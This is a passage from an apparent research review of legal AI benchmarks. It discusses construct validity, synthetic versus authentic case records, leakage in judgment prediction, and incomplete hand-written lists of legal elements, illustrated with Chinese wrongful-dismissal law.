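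Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't easily tell whether a small lead is real or comes from the particular cases in the test.

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from the review that many benchmarks are largely useless and misleading because they lack construct validity or evidence for it. That seems too strong, since a benchmark whose builders never defended it may still measure what they say it does, and a published defence can be a bad one. The review's percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same article agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The review may also be less informative about law than about AI in general, since it left out specialist venues, where some legal benchmarks appear.

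The review by Bean and colleagues makes it hard to assume that someone has already checked whether a benchmark's score shows what it is meant to show. They recommend that builders define precisely what they are measuring, control for unrelated skills, and explain how each task and metric connects to the definition. They want builders to do this at the design stage, when they can still change the tasks.

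### Estimating validity from many benchmarks

Kearns, one of the reviewers' co-authors, has also tried to put numbers on construct validity. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, builds on the latent-factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden abilities from test scores:

$$x = Lf + e$$

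$x$ is a list of one system's scores on several tests, and $f$ is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. $L$ is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each ability, and $e$ is error. If two tests measure the same ability, both should have positive loadings on it (convergent validity), and a test of something else should have a lower loading on it (discriminant validity).

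Kearns used the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles and sarcasm detection. In the ordinary version of the factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it correlated with the language models' size. This is awkward because the method is supposed to find abilities, and size is a design choice. Kearns therefore added size to the equations and rescaled the scores, which tend to rise with size along an S-shaped curve. The two largest factors then explained 41% and 36%.

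The rescaling may explain most of this, since a version with the rescaling but without size produced a similar set of factors. The full model predicted scores on new tasks with a lower average error than the next-best model (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant. The method is therefore promising for separating abilities, but it is still unclear whether it predicts new results better than other models do.

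No single benchmark could support this kind of analysis, because the method needs several tests, many systems and scores that vary. In MAP-Law, all four language models scored 1.000 on coverage and all three fixed-round baselines scored zero, so coverage can't correlate with any other score across the language models. A legal version would need a few different tests of spotting missing facts and finding current law, plus some unrelated tests, all run on many systems. If scores on the tests of finding law correlated more with one another than with the rest, there would be some reason to treat finding law as a separate skill. But if every test were synthetic, this would not show that the skill carries over to real clients.

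### The case for narrow tests

It would be unfair to dismiss a benchmark for supporting only a narrow claim. The fixed lists of elements in MAP-Law, for example, are ordinary experimental practice. If each system had written its own list, a high score might have come from good searching or just from an easy list. Cheng and colleagues also openly describe the fixed lists as part of their claim.

Cook and Hatala note that simulation also lets examiners include rare or dangerous situations without putting a patient at risk. A legal benchmark can likewise include an unusual combination of facts, or let an agent give bad advice, without harming a client.

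Benchmarks were deliberately narrow from the start. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After such grand promises went unfulfilled, the American defence research agency DARPA turned in the late 1980s to well-defined tasks with public data and a score on unseen examples. DARPA could measure progress on these tasks because it no longer tried to measure intelligence in general.

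The defence works only if the claim is as narrow as the test. The MAP-Law paper mostly keeps to this, but it goes further when it suggests that the controller would already be useful in a product. A product would have real clients and a real database, so that claim needs evidence from practice. Components can also affect one another in ways that testing them separately will miss. For example, if the list leaves out an element, the controller can reach full coverage and stop without looking for the law on that element.

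## Comparing generated cases with authentic case records

Finding out how far generated cases differ from a law firm's own files requires comparing the two directly. It helps to understand how the generator works first, because different methods of generating cases produce different mistakes.

### Two ways to invent a case

A benchmark builder can decide the facts and the correct answer first, then have the text written from them, as with the roofer case designed to fail on loss. Alternatively, the builder can let a model write the case freely and work out the answer afterwards.

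*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) compares the two orders on simpler material, short texts with one label each. It recommends fixing the label first, because the builder then controls how many examples each label gets and the model can't invent a label outside the list. The drawback is that a model given the answer may reveal it in the text. When the researchers' model wrote questions whose answer had to be "false", it used words like "only" that hinted at the answer. Rewording the questions with the answers hidden improved the results.

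The tone of a generated legal case could reveal its outcome. A model asked to write a dismissal claim that the employee loses might make the employee sound rude and the employer patient, and the system being tested could then pick the loser without applying any law.

*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful set of safeguards. The team, from the Brazilian software company Softplan, is training a small model to route letters from courts to the right unit of a public institution. Real letters with known answers are scarce and partly protected, so the team generates most of its training data. For each letter, a program draws a specification with the destination, the type of legal act, the deadline and whether the court has granted an injunction. Fixed rules derive the correct answers from the specification, and the program then writes the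 text from a stock of templates and phrases.

The safeguards deal with different ways in which this can go wrong:

- To catch shortcuts, they train a simple classifier on surface features, such as length or the presence of a certain phrase. If it predicts an answer better than chance, they rewrite the material. They also plant shortcuts on purpose to check that the test can find them.
- Some features are allowed to reveal an answer. If the institution isn't a party to a lawsuit, for example, the letter may well not concern it. They permit such a feature for that one question and check that, among letters that share it, the remaining metadata doesn't give the answer away.
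- A template for one type of legal act must not read like another. They rewrite any template that a classifier trained on the other templates misreads.
- Each decisive fact has many phrasings, and the training phrasings never appear in the test, so a model gains nothing by memorizing them.

Antunes and colleagues also warn about specifications that contradict themselves. Someone who needs a letter that does not concern the institution might change its subject but leave the institution as a party to the lawsuit. The answer key would then be wrong, because a lawsuit against the institution concerns it regardless of the letter's subject.

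The paper concedes that the safeguards "cannot certify realism". A language model helped draft the phrases, and no domain expert had reviewed them when the paper appeared. The synthetic yes-or-no questions were also nearly separable, meaning a model could get almost all of them right.

Another weakness of fixing the facts first is that the text may not match them. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, measured this for invented social-work notes. Their pipeline draws a set of facts for each note, such as the client's housing status and the documents they need, and GPT-5.2 writes the note from them. A word-matching program found 68.7% of the concrete facts in the finished notes. A language model judge, which can recognize paraphrases, found 91.7% of them, but it also classed 3.8% of all the intended facts as contradicted by the notes.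 No human checked its decisions. If a legal case had four decisive facts, each with an independent 3.8% chance of contradiction, the text of about one case in seven would contradict its own answer key.

*ASP2LJ* (2025), a system for training AI lawyers in simulated Chinese courts, generates cases without judgments. A program picks several statutes at random, and GPT-4o writes the facts, the plaintiff's complaint and the defendant's reply. GPT-4o then reviews the cases and discards those that are too simple or anomalous. Three law undergraduates checked 500 of the cases and approved 98% to 99% on each of three criteria: the case could happen, there is law to base it on, and both sides' claims are legally reasonable.

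A case can meet all three criteria and still be very different from a real case file. In the paper's sample case, a landlord sues over three months' unpaid rent at 5,000 yuan a month. The tenant replies that business is bad, admits owing the money and asks for more time. The parties dispute no facts, although the filter was meant to keep debatable cases.

A real lease dispute in *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) is much less tidy. The landlord claimed 142,082.15 yuan in rent, management fees, promotion fees, clawed-back discounts and penalties. The restaurant owner produced a closure request and a chat log to show that the restaurant had moved out on 31 May 2023, while the landlord's evidence indicated that it was still there on 7 July. The judge accepted the later date but awarded only 35,752.06 yuan, about a quarter of the claim.

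Letting a model write cases freely also makes the labels uncertain. When it trains its retriever, *ASP2LJ* treats the statutes used to prompt a case as correct answers and the other statutes returned by a keyword search as wrong. But a freely written story can easily involve a law that wasn't in the prompt, and that law could then be labeled wrong. If the same model writes and filters the cases, it may also miss its own mistakes when filtering.

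Choosing statutes at random also changes the mix of cases. The 2021 Chinese records that the researchers counted included 809,843 disputes over statutory inheritance and only one over a cargo-handling contract. The researchers wanted more rare cases because models handle them badly. GPT-4 scored 0.476 on the civil and administrative outcomes of ordinary first-instance cases, but 0.186 on real cases with rare causes of action. A benchmark's score can therefore depend heavily on the mix of cases its builder chose.

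Some evidence suggests that fixing the facts first brings the text closer to real records. Lin and colleagues compared notes from their facts-first pipeline with notes that GPT-5.2 wrote from a one-line scenario. The facts-first notes were four times closer to real notes on a measure of organization and seven times closer on a measure of meaning. However, the pipeline also used estimates of how often each fact occurs, learned from tens of thousands of real notes, and gave GPT-5.2 redacted real notes as examples of style. This information from real notes may explain more of the improvement than the order of the steps does.

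### Cases with decisive facts missing

Most generated cases contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas real claims often have information missing, which whoever decides them must first notice. In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused over 20,000 residents of fraud without adequate evidence.

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *Learning When Not to Decide* and test whether current systems can identify when a case has too little information to decide. Working with the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which let them use its guide for adjudicators, they wrote 250 questions about unemployment insurance, which supports workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Most of the topics concern why someone left a job or whether they are available for a new one. In 139 of the questions (56%), the researchers withheld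 one to four decisive facts from a complete scenario, so the correct answer is "inconclusive".

One of their examples shows how much an adjudicator may need to know. An employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. Under Colorado's guidance, the outcome depends on whether the cut was unreasonable and whether the worker objected. To decide whether it was unreasonable, the adjudicator should consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, and how colleagues in the same position reacted.

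All the systems received the same statutes and guidance. The table gives the share of questions they answered correctly.

| System | Facts missing | Complete | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed instructions | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3, detailed instructions | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
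| GPT 5.2, standard prompt | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.2, detailed instructions | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| NotebookLM, standard prompt | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| SPEC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With the standard prompt, the four systems averaged 15% on the questions with missing facts. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 0.56 overall, better than any of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. The systems did worst when few facts were missing. GPT 5.2 correctly deferred in 70% of the cases with four missing facts, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in only 7% of the cases with one.

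The standard prompt probably made this worse, because it included the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph". The detailed instructions called for an answer of "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, and all three systems that received them improved. But GPT 5.2 also began withholding decisions it should have made, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 0.85 to 0.68. Afane and colleagues call this the determination-deferral tradeoff. They found it again after adding instructions for finding gaps to five well-known prompting methods. Accuracy on incomplete cases rose to between 0.84 and 0.96, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 0.50 and 0.74.

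Their own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), separates the search for gaps from the decision. After a retriever has found the relevant passages of the guide, one agent turns them into a checklist of requirements $R$. Another compares the checklist with the facts $F$ in the question and marks each requirement as satisfied or unaddressed. The unsatisfied requirements form the gap:

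$$G = \{r \in R : r \text{ is not satisfied by } F\}$$

A third agent reviews this work and can overturn it. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing. Otherwise it decides the claim. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPEC reached 89% accuracy on both kinds of question, while the same model with the standard prompt scored 8% on incomplete cases. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 75% when one agent did all three jobs, and to 70% when only the checking and review were combined.

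The overall scores also depend on how many of the questions have facts missing. If $w$ is that share, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = w \cdot a_{\text{missing}} + (1 - w) \cdot a_{\text{complete}}$$

where the two $a$ terms are the accuracies on each kind of question. At 56%, the detailed instructions raise GPT 5.2's overall accuracy from 0.54 to 0.80. But if only 10% of the questions had facts missing, they would lower it from about 0.80 to 0.70, and the two prompts break even at about 22%. The 56% was the researchers' choice, so an agency would need to know its own rate before it could use the overall scores to choose a prompt. It would also have to weigh a wrongful denial against a needless delay.

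Afane and colleagues acknowledge that they made their gaps by removing facts, while gaps in real claims are messier. Information may be ambiguous, accounts may conflict, or the parties may disagree about whether a fact matters. Suppose an employer says it gave three warnings, but the worker remembers one chat in a corridor. SPEC treats this direct conflict as a gap that requires more fact-finding. That is sensible at first, but if there is no more evidence to find, an adjudicator has to decide whom to believe.

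SPEC also takes its checklist from the guidance the researchers used to write the questions. The missing fact therefore tends to be something the checklist covers, whereas a real claim could depend on something the guidance never mentions. SPEC's 89% is good evidence that a checklist helps with absent facts, but little evidence about disputed ones. The researchers suggest testing SPEC on actual adjudication records.

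MAP-Law's worked example has a similar problem. The controller counted the overtime element as supported after finding a statute and some judicial interpretations, but neither can show how many hours the client worked.

### What clients write

If the homeowner wrote to a lawyer about the roofer, they might spend a page on irrelevant rude texts, wrongly claim that a spoken agreement doesn't count, and never mention that someone else did the job the next morning for the same price. The written quote might be missing, and the homeowner might give a different date for the agreement in a later email. A lawyer would have to sort through all this before reaching the four elements, whereas a generated case usually presents the facts already sorted.

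Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance. The tested model receives facts that an expert has already selected and put in order, so its score shows at most how well it might serve a lawyer. The lower bound is how well it serves people without a lawyer, and at least one party is self-represented in about three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year.

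Lou and Shin draw on earlier research into what such people submit. In one survey, federal judges and court clerks complained of filings that were hard to read, left out material information or buried the important facts in a confusing story. In an experiment with a mock online court, laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. The laypeople were worse at reporting the legally relevant details. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both directions.

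Most legal benchmarks, including authentic ones built on exam questions or judgments, use input that a lawyer has prepared. Lou and Shin say this of every legal benchmark they know of, but BSARD and EQUALS contain questions from the public, and in J1-Eval the agent must draw the facts out of a simulated client.

To illustrate the gap, they took 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law-school exams, and made them harder to read. They tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) in three ways:

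- They inserted a typo every four, three or two words, so that "legal" might become "lgal" or "lehal".
- They put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it.
- They inserted two such sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer choices.

Accuracy generally fell as the typos became more frequent, though not always steadily. In all three experiments, the models ranked differently on the altered questions than on the clean ones. If this holds more widely, the model that does best on a clean benchmark may not be the best one for a member of the public.

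The evidence for this is still limited. With 100 questions, a single accuracy score can have a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, so some of the changes in rank may be due to chance. All three models were also more than a year old when the paper appeared. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and do not draw substantive conclusions from it.

The alterations also imitate a client only roughly. Scenery is easy to ignore, and Lou and Shin chose it as a best case. The roofer's rude texts would be harder to ignore because they involve the people and the dispute in the case. The experiment also leaves out the two problems that probably matter most to a lawyer, missing facts and mistaken beliefs about the law.

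### Whether practitioners can tell

One way to check generated cases is to ask practitioners whether they look real. Lin and colleagues did this with case notes from human services, where staff help people with housing, benefits and similar problems. Their collection contains 3,137 notes about 87 invented clients. Eight social workers each read the same three notes and judged which were real.

| Note | Length | Correct judgments |
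|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 152 words | 7 of 8 |
| Real | 134 words | 7 of 8 |
| Synthetic | 73 words | 1 of 8 |

The social workers were right in 15 of 24 judgments, or 62.5%, which falls within the 33% to 67% range that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as indistinguishable. This average hides differences between the notes. Four of the social workers independently said that AI writing is too polished or says too much, a rule that works on long notes but fails on a short, clipped one. With only three notes, the study can't show how often practitioners would be fooled in general.

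The social workers also noticed mistakes that took professional knowledge to see. One note described referring a client to a rapid-rehousing programme without the intake step that should come first, and in one series the client's reason for seeking help did not appear until the third note. All eight endorsed the notes for training new staff but not for work with real clients.

A simple classifier was much better than the social workers at telling synthetic notes from real ones. Lin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.966, which means that, given one random note of each kind, the classifier would pick out the synthetic one about 97% of the time. The AUC was 0.965 after they matched the notes by length, so length does not explain the result. A classifier that used only 16 surface features, such as punctuation and capital letters, still reached 0.822.

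The synthetic notes also missed much of the variety in the real ones. The researchers counted a real client as covered if a synthetic client had a similar history. The 54 synthetic clients with more than one note covered 4.3% of the real clients, while random samples of 54 real clients covered an average of 18.6% of the other real clients. The small number of synthetic clients therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The synthetic notes also contained too many referrals and too few of the clients' reactions. Lawyers might judge legal files differently, but the study is a good reason not to rely on experts' impressions alone.

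### Why a judgment is not a neutral record

Clients' files are confidential, so researchers who want authentic material usually turn to published judgments. But by the time judges write up the facts, they have heard the evidence and know the result, and they select the facts that explain it. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes the crudest form of this problem. Many papers on predicting judgments give the model the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict the model is supposed to predict.

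In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) studied outcome prediction using 33,158 claims from UK Employment Tribunal decisions. The systems saw a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, and had to predict whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. A language model wrote the summaries using a prompt designed to exclude the outcome, but at least one of two legal experts found language that revealed it in 25.6% of the 1,128 test claims.

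The researchers then had a language model look for giveaways of the outcome among the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their best systems used. It identified 200, such as "claimant failed to". A system given only these phrases scored 56.07 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives the three outcomes equal weight. The full system scored 62.27, and human experts given the same summaries scored about 51. When the researchers deleted the 200 phrases from the test cases, the full system's score fell to 60.85. When they deleted them before training as well, it scored 61.62.

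Watson and colleagues conclude that systems exploit giveaways when they can but still find useful information without them. But the list of giveaways is quite rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with the language model's decisions on only 53% of them. One of the researchers' examples of an influential giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", could simply come from the name of a common claim about wages. The phrases may therefore carry some legitimate information, and 56.07 could exaggerate the leakage. However, deleting 200 phrases does not undo the judge's selection of facts, so the high score after retraining does not prove that the remaining text is free of leakage.

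A better test uses documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Medvedeva and colleagues, in which systems did worse on such documents. They point out that these documents may also lack information the court received later, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

Liu and colleagues found a similar difference in 657 Chinese civil cases. GPT-4o correctly predicted the result of a claim 55.77% of the time when given the facts the judge had found, but 50.67% when given the evidence the parties had submitted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 56.44% to 50.80%. The evidence was itself taken from the judgments, and the researchers excluded cases where the judgment described it too vaguely, so the drop could well be larger with the original documents.

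*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) reports that in Swiss decisions, the facts become more general and summarized at each higher level of appeal. A benchmark built on supreme-court judgments may therefore keep less of the messy detail of a client's original account than one built on trial decisions.

Judgments also cover an unrepresentative sample of disputes. An employer that clearly owes wages may pay after the first letter, and an employee with a hopeless claim may give up. Disputes are more likely to reach a judge when both sides expect to win or can't agree on an amount. A system tested only on judgments is therefore tested on few of the easy claims that a law firm handles every week.

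*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) avoids part of this problem by using only filings made before the outcome and by including settlement as a possible result. Its forecasts were correct for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. The filings still leave out disputes that never reached a court. For a benchmark about advising clients, the best authentic records would be lawyers' own files, including those of clients who settled or gave up.

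### How to compare the two sets

A benchmark builder with access to such files can compare them with the generated cases in a few days of lawyers' time. The files can stay at the firm, which could publish only the counts. Lin and colleagues similarly kept their unredacted notes on local machines.

1. **Match the samples.** Choose the same types of case at the same stage. If the benchmark gives the system a client's first message, compare it with real first messages, not with whole files. Then split the authentic records randomly into two halves and compare them with each other at every step below. Generated cases should differ from real ones by little more than the two halves do.
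2. **Measure length.** Count the words, messages and documents in each case. Compare the spread as well as the average, because a generator may produce cases of the right average length that are all about the same size.
3. **Count irrelevant facts.** Have two lawyers separately break each record into single statements and mark those that bear on no legal element. They should work from the law and not from the benchmark's own element template, or they will mark a fact as irrelevant because the template left out its element. Report how often they agree.
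4. **Count contradictions.** Look for pairs of statements that can't both be true. Count conflicts between the parties separately from changes in one person's account, and note which ones affect an element.
5. **Measure the rate of missing elements.** For each element in each record, have a lawyer say whether the facts are enough to decide it. Divide the number of failures by the number of elements checked. Record whether the information was absent, ambiguous or disputed, since these call for different responses.
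6. **Ask experts to sort the records blind.** Remove names and other identifying details, mix the two sets and have practitioners say which records are real and why. Use several dozen records, including short ones, and report the result for each.
7. **Train a classifier to do the same.** If it succeeds, repeat the test with matched lengths and then with surface features only. This helps to show whether the difference is mostly one of style.

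Some of these differences are easy to correct. If 10% of real claims lack a decisive fact and 56% of the generated ones do, the builder can reweight the scores with the formula above. A missing kind of case is harder to fix. If the generator produced no cases with contradictions, for example, there are none to reweight.

Generated cases can be useful even if they are distinguishable from authentic records. Lin and colleagues judge their notes by whether they are useful for a particular purpose, and the same standard makes sense for a legal benchmark. Typos may hardly affect a test of whether a system applies the overtime rules correctly, while contradictions could invalidate a test of whether it stops asking questions at the right time. The benchmark's builder can check which differences matter by editing the generated cases. For example, MAP-Law's consultations start from a short query and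 probably contain few contradictions. Cheng and colleagues could add conflicting dates and irrelevant complaints to half of them, at the rates found in real files, and see whether the controller still covers every element.

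## Checking the hand-written lists of legal elements

Even with realistic cases, coverage would still depend on who wrote the list of elements and how well. In MAP-Law, the same list guides the controller's searches and defines the coverage score, so the controller loses no points for missing a condition that the list's author forgot.

Cheng and colleagues' generator draws each dialogue from a template and attaches the case type, the elements and the key statutes as ground truth. A condition missing from the template will therefore probably be missing from the client's story too, so reading the fifty cases is unlikely to reveal the omission.

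### The work that a template removes

Clients don't tell a lawyer which list of legal elements applies to their case. Suppose a worker complains that her employer never registered her for social insurance. Under a 2020 interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court, a claim against the employer for her lost benefits is a labour dispute if the insurance agency can no longer correct the missing registration. A claim against the agency for payment is not. A system that receives the label "social insurance" and a ready-made list can proceed without asking which claim she means.

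The choice of claim can also change what the client should do next. A labour dispute normally goes to arbitration before court. But under the same interpretation, a worker who has a written IOU from the employer for unpaid wages, and no other dispute about the job, can sue directly. A wage-arrears template could list every condition for recovering the wages and still wrongly send this worker to arbitration.

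Exceptions and defences are easy to leave out because they often concern facts the client has no reason to mention. For example, an employee who complains about her dismissal may not say that she is pregnant, but a lawyer would know to ask because pregnancy could make the dismissal unlawful.

A bare list also doesn't show who has to prove each condition. If an employer says it trained an employee, the employee denies it, and neither has any records, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. MAP-Law's support labels can't record who has it.

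The effect of an incomplete list is easy to write down. If $E$ is the template and $L$ is the set of conditions that the law imposes in a particular case, a system with perfect coverage may have dealt with only this share of the law:

$$\frac{|E \cap L|}{|L|}$$

A template that lists four of six conditions covers two-thirds of them, but the reported score is still 1.000. Even two-thirds may be too high, since one missing condition can decide the case.

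### A dismissal with full coverage and the wrong answer

Wrongful dismissal is one of MAP-Law's case types, and China's Labour Contract Law deals with it briefly enough to check a template line by line. Here is a plausible short one, invented for this example:

1. There was an employment relationship.
2. The employer ended the contract without the employee's agreement.
3. The employer had a ground that the law allows.
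4. The employer gave 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

The text at China Justice Observer supports most of this. Article 39 allows dismissal for faults such as a serious breach of company rules. Article 40 covers situations without fault, such as an employee who remains incompetent after training or a transfer. The notice requirement on the template's fourth line applies only to dismissals under Article 40, so the template is slightly wrong for anyone dismissed for misconduct.

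It also omits two conditions. Article 42 prohibits Article 40 dismissals of certain employees, including those who are pregnant or in a prescribed period of medical treatment. Article 43 requires an employer that intends to dismiss someone to tell the trade union its reasons in advance. Leaving mass redundancies aside, the rule looks roughly like this:

$$\text{lawful} = \big(F \lor (N \land W \land \lnot P)\big) \land U$$

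$F$ is a fault under Article 39, $N$ is a no-fault ground under Article 40, and $W$ is the written notice or extra pay. $P$ means Article 42 protects the employee, and $U$ means the employer has met any duty to notify the union. The template has no line for $P$ or $U$, and because it is a flat list, it can't represent the "or" between fault and no-fault grounds.

Suppose a clerk has worked for a company for exactly four years and earns 10,000 yuan a month. She made too many errors, the company trained her, the errors continued, and it dismissed her with 30 days' written notice. The company has a trade union but did not notify it of the dismissal. An agent could find support for all four lines, so its coverage would be 100%. It would probably tell her that the dismissal was lawful and that she should receive 40,000 yuan under Articles 46 and 47, which is one month's salary for each year of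 service.

By following that advice, she could lose another 40,000 yuan, or her job. According to CBL Translations, a firm that writes about Chinese employment law, Article 47 of the Supreme People's Court's interpretation makes a dismissal unlawful if the employer has a union and fails to notify it. The employer can still correct the omission before the employee sues. If it doesn't, Article 48 of the Labour Contract Law lets the clerk ask for her job back or take compensation of twice the normal severance under Article 87.

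This has happened in at least one real case. China Labour Bulletin reports that a court in Chengdu awarded a Ms Gao 19,600 yuan in double compensation because her employer had not informed the union. The company had accused her of working for an insurance firm at the same time. Holding a second job can be a fault under Article 39, and Article 46 does not provide severance for dismissals on that ground. If the company had proved the fault and notified the union, it might have owed her no severance.

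Adding "the employer notified the union" to the template would fix the clerk's case but could cause mistakes in other cases, because courts disagree about whether this requirement applies to employers that have no union. CBL Translations describes a 2020 ruling in which a Beijing appeal court did not require notice from such an employer. Law.asia's *Termination without notice to labour union ruled lawful in Chongqing* describes a similar ruling, reported in 2014. In Jiangsu, however, a local law requires notice even from employers without a union, and the province's high court refused to reopen a case that an employer had lost on this point.

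The table applies these rules to the clerk. The four-line template gives full coverage and the same 40,000 yuan in every row.

| What the company did about the union | Likely result for the clerk |
|---|---|
| Told its union before dismissing her | 40,000 yuan |
| Told its union afterwards, but before she sued | 40,000 yuan |
| Has a union and never told it | Her job back, or 80,000 yuan |
| Has no union and told nobody, in Beijing | Probably 40,000 yuan |
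| Has no union and told nobody, in Jiangsu | Her job back, or 80,000 yuan |

A longer list might not help a MAP-Law agent either. With five elements, support for the original four gives a coverage of 0.80, which is below the stopping threshold of 0.85. But Cheng and colleagues' prompt lets the language model conclude once coverage reaches 0.7, so it could stop without looking into the union. If it continued and found Article 43, the program might count the fifth element as supported. But Article 43 wouldn't establish whether the company told the union, and the clerk may well not know.

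Both the DeepSeek controller and the rule-based one covered every element in all five of MAP-Law's dismissal cases, but those scores can't show whether the dismissal template has a line about the union.

### Older attempts to write law as rules

People tried to turn law into lists long before language models existed. The rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and asked the user for the facts. The best-known legal example is from 1986, when Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published much of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a computer program.

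A programmer can copy some parts of the Act almost directly, such as the rule that a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled there. The Act also requires people who apply for naturalisation to be of good character. A program can store that requirement, but a person still has to judge whether each applicant meets it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had already explained why this happens. He argued that general words have a settled core and unsettled edges, which he called open texture, and that at the edges a judge has to make a choice. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly applies to a car, but it is less clear whether it applies to a bicycle or roller skates.

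The same problem affects the line "the employer had a ground that the law allows". The clerk's case depends on whether she was "incompetent" and whether what the company gave her counts as "training". The template names the condition but omits most of the legal analysis needed to decide whether it is met. It also cannot represent "or" and "unless", which the old expert systems could.

### When different people code the same law

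Writing down the elements of a law does not seem to be a mechanical job. Experiments with programmers suggest that two people given the same law can produce quite different lists, even for a speed limit.

Robohub reported that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. The programmers worked separately with data from a car's hour-long commute. According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. A programmer has to decide, for example, whether a driver who speeds for a minute commits one violation or sixty.

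In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online tool that tells people whether a provision applies to them. This task is closer to writing an element template. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student.

The excerpt concerns debts that bankruptcy does not cancel: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, child support or alimony, and student loans, which have an exception for "undue hardship". The researchers chose it because its structure is undisputed while "undue hardship" is vague. To be correct, a tool only has to consider each type of debt separately.

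Only two of the fifteen tools were correct and complete, one from each type of team. Several teams thought people could escape a debt from fraud by enrolling in a school. Other teams' tools stopped asking questions once a user reported child support, so the user never learned whether a student loan might qualify for relief.

The law students usually understood the provision, but problems often began when they wrote an outline or flowchart for their programmer partners. Some of these didn't show where the questions should stop or how to handle someone with several debts. The programmers then treated the outline as the authority, even when the law student corrected it aloud. A benchmark builder who codes a lawyer's list could easily make the same mistake.

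The teams also handled "undue hardship" in very different ways:

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left the phrase for the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it and ruled out relief for all student loans | 1 | 0 |
| Applied a strict version of the courts' standards | 0 | 5 |
| Left it to an outside lawyer | 0 | 1 |

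Federal appeals courts disagree on what the borrower must prove, so even a perfect reading of the case law would not have produced a single list. Most require three things, including a good-faith effort to repay, while two use a more lenient standard that considers all the circumstances. A template that is correct for New York could therefore be wrong for Massachusetts.

These results probably exaggerate how badly a professional team would do, because the participants were mostly students and had at most five hours. Many of their mistakes were plain misreadings rather than reasonable differences of legal opinion. But they didn't notice the mistakes, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing the tool. A lawyer should therefore check what the program does with a template, as well as write the template.

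### What happens when elements define relevance

An element list can also make a test easier than it looks. In *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) found an example in benchmarks that use real criminal judgments. In these tests, a system reads the facts of one case and ranks earlier judgments by relevance.

The annotation guide for LeCaRDv2, one of the benchmarks, reserves the highest relevance levels for cases where the key elements of the crime match. Those elements largely determine the charge (the name of the offence), so two cases of intentional injury will usually count as relevant to each other. Liu and colleagues wanted to know how much of a good score comes from matching charges alone.

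They built a simple rule that puts every judgment with the same main charge as the query first. Within each group, it sorts the judgments with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. The rule takes the charges from the benchmark's own labels and involves no trained ranking model. They then calculated how much of the gap between BM25 and the best trained system it closed:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{\text{charge rule} - \text{BM25}}{\text{best trained system} - \text{BM25}}$$

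The scores below are NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts the most relevant judgments near the top of its first ten results.

| Benchmark | Queries | BM25 | Charge rule | Best trained system | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 | 160 | 0.7423 | 0.8762 | 0.8774 | 99.2% |
| LeCaRDv1 | 104 | 0.6823 | 0.8195 | 0.8449 | 84.3% |
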